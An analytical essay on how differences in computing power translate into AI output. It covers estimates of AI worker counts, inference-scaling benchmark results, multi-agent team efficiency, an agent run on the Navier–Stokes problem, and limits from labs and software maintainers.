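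Long thinking can also make AI workers more expensive than people. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for between $1 and $10, while the engineer might cost $50 to $100. If the model needed 100 times as much computation, the same work would cost between $100 and $1,000. Ord suggests that few employers would want to pay for the first AI systems to match human ability, at least for a period.

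This strengthens the case for computing power as an advantage. As Ord argues, stealing a model's parameters brings little economic benefit when most of the total cost comes from running the model.

### Checking the published estimates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the size that computing clusters should reach by about 2027. He also compares powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, as Fortune (2026) reports. The two figures are compatible because two million copies working at 25 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

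Running a million copies looks achievable, at least for a model like Kimi K2.6. SemiAnalysis's measurements imply that a GB200 chip can run at most 15 copies at 103 tokens a second each, so a million copies would need at least 67,000 chips. A larger model or longer inputs would require considerably more chips.

The upper end of the speed range is harder to reach. If people think at about eight tokens a second, as Denain and colleagues' figures imply, then 10 times human speed is about 80 tokens a second and 100 times is about 800. SemiAnalysis measured 141 tokens a second, about 17 times human speed, and reaching even that speed meant running far fewer copies. Amodei also accepts that the physical world and other software may slow fast copies down.

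AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, similarly predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its compute. That again equals the thinking of 50 million people. But thinking speed gives the higher estimate of Denain and colleagues' two measures, so both forecasts probably overstate the amount of finished work.

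On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that OpenAI might have 10 million AI laborers in 2026, 100 million the next year and a billion the year after. The first figure is plausible because it is close to Denain and colleagues' estimate for late 2025. Dwarkesh Patel also guessed that a gigawatt of computing power could support roughly a million white-collar workers. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI to have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean about five million workers.

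Counting agents instead of workers gives a much higher number. In the AA-AgentPerf results, according to Forkast, GB300 chips ran 91,507 coding agents per megawatt at a minimum of 20 tokens a second. That is over 90 million agents per gigawatt, about 90 times Dwarkesh Patel's figure. Much of the gap probably arises because Nvidia ran an efficient open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and because every running session counts as an agent, whether or not it finishes anything useful.

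In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips that manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists the exact range as 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable current models. Counting nights and weekends, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The estimate is a ceiling, because developers will use some of the chips for training and many may go unused until data centers are ready.

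### How efficiency changes the count

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that the number of AI workers will grow tenfold a year combines two trends. The leading developers' compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling by about two-thirds a year. Together these give 12- to 15-fold growth, which Patel rounds down to tenfold. The second trend comes from better software, which therefore accounts for a good part of the forecast growth.

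Prices have fallen even faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has dropped by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found annual declines of five- to tenfold. These figures can't replace Patel's threefold estimate, because prices also fall when chips improve. Patel already includes better chips in the growth of compute, so using the price figures would count them twice.

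The forecast also assumes that next year's 100 million laborers would be about as capable as this year's 10 million. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models has been rising by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. If a developer's stock of chips grew 4.5-fold in a year while its best model came to need nine times as much compute per task, the developer could run only half as many copies of its best model as a year earlier. It could still run many more copies of the old model.

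Models that need less computing power can make up for a shortage of chips if they are good enough. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware needed to run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents could instead run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rival with a tenth of that hardware could therefore run 190 million DeepSeek agents, more than the number of frontier agents that all of the hardware could run. The DeepSeek agents would be less capable, so the rival would benefit only on tasks they can do reliably.

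When both companies adopt the same efficiency gains, the ratio between the numbers of AI workers they can run stays the same. At Patel's rate of threefold a year, a company with a tenth of its rival's chips would have to be about two years ahead in efficiency to make up the difference.

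## How much better does the same model get with more computation per task?

The same model usually solves more problems when it uses more computation on each one, but every further gain takes several times as many tokens as the last. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on security tasks by about the same number of percentage points. On medical questions, letting a model work for longer made almost no difference.

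### Three ways to spend more on one task

A model can reason for longer within a single attempt, building on earlier steps and changing its approach when it finds a mistake. Very long attempts exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so developers have the model replace its earlier work with a summary and continue.

A model can also attempt the same problem many times from scratch. These runs can happen at the same time, so the answer comes sooner, but none of them benefits from what another found. Someone then has to pick the right answer.

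Several agents can also share the problem. Typically one splits it into parts, others work on the parts, and they exchange messages along the way.

### Why repeated attempts need a checker

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100.

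Repeated attempts are only useful if someone can tell which answer is right. Picking one of the 100 answers at random still gives only a 5% chance of getting a right one. A computer can check a formal proof or a program with good tests almost perfectly. A weaker checker limits how reliable the accepted answers can be. If it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts all 50 right answers and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right only about half the time, and more attempts don't change that. For an accepted answer to be right 95% of the time, the checker would have to accept fewer than three of every thousand wrong answers.

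Without a checker, a developer can take the model's most common answer. That works when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which is doubtful if it's right only 5% of the time.

The attempts also have to be independent, and copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. A 5% average success rate might mean a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts would then solve about 50% of the problems, not 99%.

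Differences in difficulty also help explain why returns diminish so steadily. In a set of 100 problems, a model might have a 10% chance per attempt on 20 of them, 1% on another 20, 0.1% on another 20, 0.01% on another 20, and no chance on the last 20. With a perfect checker, ten attempts per problem would solve about 15 problems, 100 attempts about 35, and 1,000 attempts about 55. Each tenfold increase adds about 20 problems because it brings the next-hardest group within reach. The gains stop at 80 problems because more attempts can't solve the last 20.

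### What AISI measured

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five main benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and an overlapping group of ten models on two security benchmarks. Each attempt had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the models could submit new answers repeatedly. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the researchers let the models know whether each answer was correct.

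The table shows the average gain from raising the usual published budget to AISI's limit. The last two columns compare one long attempt with ten short ones that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Gain (points) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
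| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual token budgets were already large. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on these benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

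These scores are generous because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model could not tell which one. The column for ten short attempts likewise applies only if someone can identify the best of the ten. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

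Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting repeatedly added 25 points when the models were told whether they were right, but only 9 when they weren't. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the effect of feedback was too small to be sure of. Models can run code on both, so they may have been able to check much of their own work.

Newer models usually made better use of large token budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, although they didn't always need fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. This benchmark had only 12 problems, so the results on one or two could change this pattern. Newer models also gained less from splitting their tokens among separate attempts. Three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

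If newer models keep getting better at using tokens, a given advantage in computing power will be worth more with each generation, even between rivals whose models are equally good. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

### A logarithmic curve

The clearest measurements come from security tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so going from 1 million to 2 million tokens helps about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

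A longer exercise with 32 steps gave a similar result. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Better models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, the average rose almost sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models did plateau on a 32-step exercise. The oldest probably couldn't get any further, and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

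AISI paid about $10 on average, and never more than $60, for each run with a limit of 50 million tokens. Almost any company could afford that for a few important problems. The advantage of a large computing fleet is that its owner can afford it for millions of problems.

Returns look better when we measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI estimated the longest security tasks, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the best models could complete at least 80% of the time. The limit was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so twenty times as many tokens allowed tasks about seven times as long. If that relationship is steady, ten times as many tokens would allow tasks about four and a half times as long.

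Models use more computation partly because longer jobs take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. A model that uses 40 times as many tokens for a 40-hour job as for a one-hour job is equally efficient on both. AISI found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human working time, though it tested only software and security tasks, and individual tasks varied a lot.

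### Trading training for inference

A developer with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by running it for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute to do equally well. This corresponds to c = 1.4 in Epoch AI's formula from earlier.

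This number is only a rough guide because it rests on one benchmark of graduate-level science questions. On that benchmark, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, put the increase at between one and two orders of magnitude.

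Developers pay for training once but for inference on every task. Suppose one company spends $1 billion on training and $1 per task, while its rival spends $100 million on training and, at the 25-fold rate, $25 per task. The rival saves $900 million on training but spends $24 more on each task, so its total spending is higher beyond 37.5 million tasks. The weaker model makes sense for a small number of valuable problems, but it is a poor basis for a high-volume business.

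The trade between training compute and inference compute also works only within limits. On a plot of one against the other, the combinations that give the same score form a roughly L-shaped line. A developer can exchange one for the other near the corner, but along the arms, more of one hardly reduces how much of the other is needed. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off at some number of tokens in every period studied, although newer models could generally use more tokens before this happened.

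The rate of improvement also varies by task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. A weaker model can therefore catch up through longer reasoning mainly on tasks it can already almost do.

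### What teams of agents add

A team can work faster than one agent only on the parts of a job that can be done at the same time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts a standard rule from computer science, Amdahl's law, to agents. If a fraction F of the work can be divided among N agents, who work together with efficiency E, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − F) + F ÷ (N × E))

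If 80% of the work can be divided among agents, with an efficiency of 80%, four agents finish the job 2.2 times as fast as one agent working alone, and 16 agents finish it 3.8 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed five times, because the remaining fifth of the work takes the same time however many agents there are. A company with 1,000 agents on this job would be less than 5% faster than one with 100.

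Discussion between agents also uses tokens. *PACE* (2026) calculates the tokens left for each agent in each round as the total budget minus overhead, divided by the number of agents times the number of rounds. If ten agents hold five rounds on a budget of 1 million tokens, and instructions and message histories take up 20,000 tokens per agent, each agent has 16,000 tokens per round. A single agent would have 980,000 for one continuous line of thought.

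In theory, too, a single agent should do well against a team that uses the same number of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full material they summarize. An agent that sees all the material and uses it perfectly will therefore do at least as well as a team that works from summaries. But real models don't use long texts perfectly, and some jobs involve more material than one agent can take in.

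When computation is held equal, whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources at once, the best kind of team raised the average score from 35% to 63%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst cut the score from 57% to 17%. One team assigned separate agents to find a recipe, check the available materials and make the item, though only the last step needed any work.

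Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds, teams will become less useful on any given task as AI models improve. However, the statistical model behind this finding explained only about 37% of the variation in results, and the AI models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

Results from smaller discussion groups are similar. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had between one and eight agents discuss exam questions. In one version of the test, accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The models were fairly old, and the smallest didn't benefit from discussion. In software development, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, found that token use per agent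 was lowest with about eight agents, while total token use kept rising. This result covers only token use, so it doesn't show how many agents produce the best software.

An owner of many chips can add agents without reducing the computation each one gets. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of agents, all using the same OpenAI model, six hours to reproduce existing software. Across five programs, the average share of tests passed was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one program, a document converter, a single agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%. The gains look roughly logarithmic in the number of agents, with some flattening at the end.

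Agents working in parallel may all get stuck. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks. On one of these, the best score rose by 21%, but the second half of the budget added only 1.2%. Letting the agents communicate didn't prevent the slowdown. On another task, a team that periodically discarded its earlier work finished 15% ahead of agents that kept theirs.

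Checking can become the bottleneck too. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system with more than 1,000 agent sessions whose test chips were only 13% busy, even though agents were queuing to use them. Each agent reserved a chip while still preparing its test. After a restart that fixed this and several other problems, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates an hour on the same chips. Testing may also need more hardware than running the model. For one task in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a team of 100 agents needed 40 chips to run the model and 100 more to evaluate the team's work.

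### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest team of agents with a famous result so far solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run, which used an unreleased model:

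1. Researchers gave different versions of several famous problems to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours.
3. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
4. They used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
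5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second. By Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, one rack of 72 chips could run all the agents at this rate if their inputs were short, but it would take about 40 racks if the inputs were very long. OpenAI's model may well need more, but 40 racks hold fewer than 3,000 chips, a very small part of the company's fleet.

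The cost was also modest. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put it at several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens written for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. A company with an equally good model and a tenth of OpenAI's chips could have done the same run, but it couldn't have done as many runs like it.

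We don't know how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI hasn't reported what 1,000 agents would have achieved with the same model and the same help from researchers. The researchers also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model during the run. The agents built on human work. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems with publicly available models, and Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from that work. OpenAI denies having seen it but says it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products improved its models.

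### Where more computation helps little

Extra tokens can't supply a fact the model never learned or a detail it fails to see. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave eight models three tries at each of its visual questions, all of which people can solve. The best model answered only 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once. A model that misreads an image will probably reason from the same mistake each time, so its attempts are far from independent.

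On HealthBench, longer attempts barely helped, but ten short ones raised the score from 50% to 78% if someone could choose the best. The models could often produce a better answer but couldn't select it, so the gain might be of little use to a doctor who had to read ten answers to every question.

AISI suggests that gains are largest where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming and mathematics, and may be smaller where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

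Even on suitable tasks, adding more tokens eventually becomes wasteful. AISI divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success first fell as the budget grew, because very short attempts almost never worked. It then rose, because the extra tokens mostly went to attempts that had already gone wrong.

### What a tenfold or hundredfold advantage buys

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, this means about 18 points for each tenfold increase:

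success rate = 5% + 18 points × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 2 million)

Now suppose three companies run this same model on the same number of tasks, but with different amounts of computation.

| Computation | Tokens per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 million | 5% |
| Ten times as much | 20 million | 23% |
| A hundred times as much | 200 million | 41% |

The last row assumes that the curve continues well beyond 50 million tokens. Ten times the computation produces 4.6 times as many successes, and a hundred times produces about eight times as many. If many tasks were equally valuable, the larger companies would do better to attempt more of them than to use more computation on each. But if only a few problems matter, such as finding one particular proof, the higher success rate may be worth the extra computation.

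A better model can make up for a smaller token budget. Suppose one company's model succeeds five percentage points more often than its rival's at every budget. With 20 million tokens per task, the better model succeeds 28% of the time. The rival's model reaches 26% with 30 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The better model stays ahead as long as the rival uses less than about 1.9 times as many tokens. To offset a tenfold advantage in tokens, it would have to be 18 points better, and to offset a hundredfold advantage, 36 points.

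On flatter curves, a small lead in model quality is worth much more. Converting the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured into points per tenfold increase gives these rough figures:

| Tasks | Points per tenfold increase | Extra tokens needed to make up five points |
|---|---|---|
| Security (AISI's example) | 18 | 1.9 times |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 2.7 times |
| TerminalBench | 9 | 3.5 times |
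| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 6 times |
| SWE-Bench Pro, above 16 million tokens | 1 | about 100,000 times |

A company with ten times its rival's chips could overcome a five-point deficit on the first four kinds of task. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the models had nearly stopped improving, no realistic number of chips would be enough, so the company would need a better model.

The calculation assumes that the better model leads by the same amount at every budget. If it also makes better use of extra tokens, its lead grows. Suppose two models both score 5% with 2 million tokens, but one gains 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens and the other gains 16. To match the better model's score at 20 million tokens, the weaker one needs about 36 million, or 1.8 times as many. To match its score at 200 million, the weaker one needs about 630 million, or 3.2 times as many. A benchmark limited to 2 million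 tokens would show the two models as equal.

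## In which contests does running more AI win?

A company with ten times its rival's computing power and an equally good model should win about nine in ten races to a single discovery. As long as customers want more than the two companies can supply, it can sell about ten times as much as its rival. But if the work also needs a laboratory, a volunteer programmer or a good manager, having ten times as many AI workers may not even double what the company achieves.

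### How output can grow faster than computing power

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, derived Epoch AI's formula, in which output is proportional to I × Tᶜ, from the two assumptions described earlier. If a developer can swap training for inference at a steady rate, then for any factor x,

f(T, I) = f(T ÷ x, I × xᶜ)

Now let x equal T. Training compute shrinks to a single unit, and inference compute grows by a factor of Tᶜ to make up for it:

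f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ) = g(1) × I × Tᶜ

The last step uses the other assumption, that twice as many copies produce twice as much. Since g(1), the output per unit of inference compute after one unit of training, is a constant, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ. With c = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Training compute | Inference compute | Total compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
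| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ, which is 4 when c is 1 and 5.3 at Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of 1.4. Output more than doubles whenever c is above zero, because the developer trains the better model only once and every copy then gets more done with the same chips.

The formula also implies that output is highest when training gets c ÷ (1 + c) of the compute, which is half when c is 1. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same rule by finding the least compute needed for a given level of performance.

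A leader with more compute has a much smaller advantage when its rival's model is equally good. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and the follower has one, and both split their compute evenly between training and inference. With c = 1, the leader produces 100 times as much, because it has ten times the inference compute and its model produces ten times as much per unit. If the follower obtains an equally good model, the gap falls to ten. If it copies that model and does no training, it can use its whole unit for inference while the leader uses five, so the gap falls to five.

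Erdil and Besiroglu also imagine an economy in which AI builds the chips and all output goes into making more of them. Each time the chip stock doubles, training compute doubles too and the growth rate rises by a factor of 2ᶜ, so growth keeps accelerating. With c = 1, a leader with ten times the chips and ten times the training compute would at first grow ten times as fast as the follower. If both always had the same model, they would grow at the same rate and the leader would stay ten times as large.

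### Where the formula breaks down

Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only within a limited range, but that doesn't by itself rule out increasing returns. Doubling both leaves their ratio unchanged, so if the trade works at the current ratio, it can keep working as the fleet grows.

But it can't work forever. With c = 1, a fleet N times as large would produce N² times as many tokens, so each token would get 1/N as much computation. A large enough fleet would use less than one arithmetic operation per token, which is impossible. Epoch AI points out that there must be some amount of training beyond which a model gets no better at a given task. Past that point, doubling all compute only doubles output.

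Some tasks are also impossible for a weaker model, however long it runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. It also says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, so c is probably least certain for the newest training methods.

The formula also leaves out the value of the output. A hundred proofs of the same theorem are worth little more than one.

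### Five kinds of contest

In the table, both rivals run the same model, and one has ten times the other's inference compute.

| Contest | What the larger company gets |
|---|---|
| Many separate tasks, all equally valuable | Ten times the output |
| A race to one discovery | First place about 91% of the time |
| Quality that rises with the logarithm of compute | One fixed step in quality |
| A task that is soon done well enough | Almost nothing |
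| Work that needs another input just as much | 1.8 times the output |

In a race to one discovery, the first success is equally likely to come from any attempt if each has the same small chance of succeeding. The larger company makes ten of every eleven attempts, so it has a 10/11 chance of winning. But the smaller company has an 85% chance of winning at least one of 20 separate races. If the larger company would need a month on average and the smaller one ten months, a two-month head start raises the smaller company's chance of winning a race from 9% to 26%.

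This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If ten times as many agents come up with only three times as many different ideas, the larger company's chance falls to 75%. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without reasoning kept proposing similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. None of the models spontaneously suggested that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more readily, and running more copies would probably not change that.

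In other races, the work is a fixed list of tasks that must all be finished, such as checking every case in a proof. The larger company always wins these races unless the smaller one starts early enough.

In some contests, quality rises with the logarithm of compute. On AISI's security curve, for example, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 18 percentage points to the success rate. How much that helps depends on how the prize is awarded. Suppose a small company solves a problem 40% of the time, a larger one with ten times the compute solves it 58% of the time, and a customer pays only if exactly one of them succeeds. If their results are independent, the larger company gets paid 35% of the time and the smaller one 17%, so ten times the compute only roughly doubles the chance of being paid.

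**Extra computing power helps little on a task that is soon done well enough.** If a model succeeds half the time and a perfect checker identifies its successes, ten attempts will produce at least one success 99.9% of the time, so a company that can run 100 attempts gains almost nothing.

Scores can also level off well before a task is done. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on breaking into computer systems and on investigating break-ins from logs. Raising the spending limit on each break-in challenge from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the success rate of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.4%. On investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% at the $2.10 limit, with about an eighth as many searches and other tool calls. The investigations required knowing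 where to look, and a better model helped far more than a bigger budget. The investigation scores are probably too high, because the questions are old and public and models could answer some of them without seeing the logs.

**Work that needs another input.** If a project needs AI labor A and some other input L, such as laboratory capacity, the harmonic mean is a simple way to combine them:

output = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/L)

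The smaller company has one unit of AI labor and one unit of laboratory capacity, so its output is 1. The larger company has ten units of AI labor and the same laboratory capacity, so its output is 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. However much AI labor it added, its output would stay below 2. It's as if the smaller company spent half of each project thinking and half testing, and extra AI labor sped up only the thinking.

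The smaller company could match the larger company's output by building ten times the laboratory capacity instead of buying chips. But the larger company gains more from added laboratories. If both double their laboratory capacity, the larger company's output rises by 83%, from 1.8 to 3.3, while the smaller company's rises by a third. A company with more AI labor than it can use therefore has a strong reason to buy more of whatever limits its output.

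### Finding and fixing software flaws

Running more AI finds more security flaws, because there are many flaws and a model can search each piece of software separately, but fixing them takes people. Anthropic has used its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By November 2, it had listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. The people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers, had received 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629.

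If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to computing power, a company with a tenth of the chips would have found about 3,800. The same security firms could have reviewed all of those, so ten times the chips would have produced only 1.7 times as many reviewed flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, reporting that Anthropic's list grew by nearly 12,000 flaws between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, to 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the higher count of 629 fixes includes those by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report, and notes that VulnCheck sells its own data on software flaws. The higher count is still under 2% of the list.

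A long list of flaws could still be useful if its severity ratings were reliable enough for people to fix the worst ones first. But in an analysis Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

VulnCheck counted more than 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. It had warned that the longer flaws remain unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find and fix them first. If that explains the duplicates, separate searches often find the same flaws, and a second large fleet searching the same software would find fewer new flaws than the first.

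Running more AI to find software flaws is more useful to a company that owns the code, because it can turn extra searching into fixes much more easily than an outsider can. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers used one of its models to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. But some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design fixes.

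AI-written fixes haven't removed the bottleneck yet. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had models from OpenAI and Anthropic repair six serious security flaws under a range of conditions. Few of the repairs closed every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking something else. Many passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Running more copies of a model could produce more repairs, but skilled engineers would still have to check them.

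An attacker needs only one usable flaw and doesn't have to wait for a maintainer or a security firm. Attacking is therefore closer to a race for a single discovery, and extra chips should help attackers more than defenders as long as fixes lag behind. The flaws that Anthropic found show little sign of this. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 that had received a public identification number. But that count leaves out any flaws that attackers discovered themselves, which matter most here.

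### Laboratory science

In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users.

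Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it this way. Checking a predicted protein, unlike checking a proof, requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

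Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives a more extreme example than the harmonic mean. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. Consistent with this, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing made up over half of the average academic scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

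Faster thinking can still help a laboratory if it leads to better choices about what to test. A company with ten times its rival's compute could examine ten times as many candidate drugs before testing the same number. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that scientists should choose what to test by how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. The benefit depends on how well a model can judge ideas. Evans found that AI judges agreed only weakly with expert scientists, although a small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better than the leading models. For now, running more AI may produce more candidates without making it much easier to pick the best ones.

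### AI research

Extra compute is unusually useful in AI research because the experiments run on chips too. A developer with ten times the compute can run ten times as many agents and ten times as many experiments for them, but the extra chips won't give it good judgment about which experiments to run.

An AI developer with ten times its rival's chips can do ten times as much thinking and run ten times as many experiments, but with the same judgment. If these three inputs are equally important, the harmonic mean gives it an output of 3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1 + 1), or 2.5 times its rival's. A biology company with ten times the chips but the same laboratories and judgment would get 3 ÷ (0.1 + 1 + 1), or 1.4 times. The equal weights are only an illustration, but a gap in computing power should matter more in AI research than in any field that depends on physical experiments.

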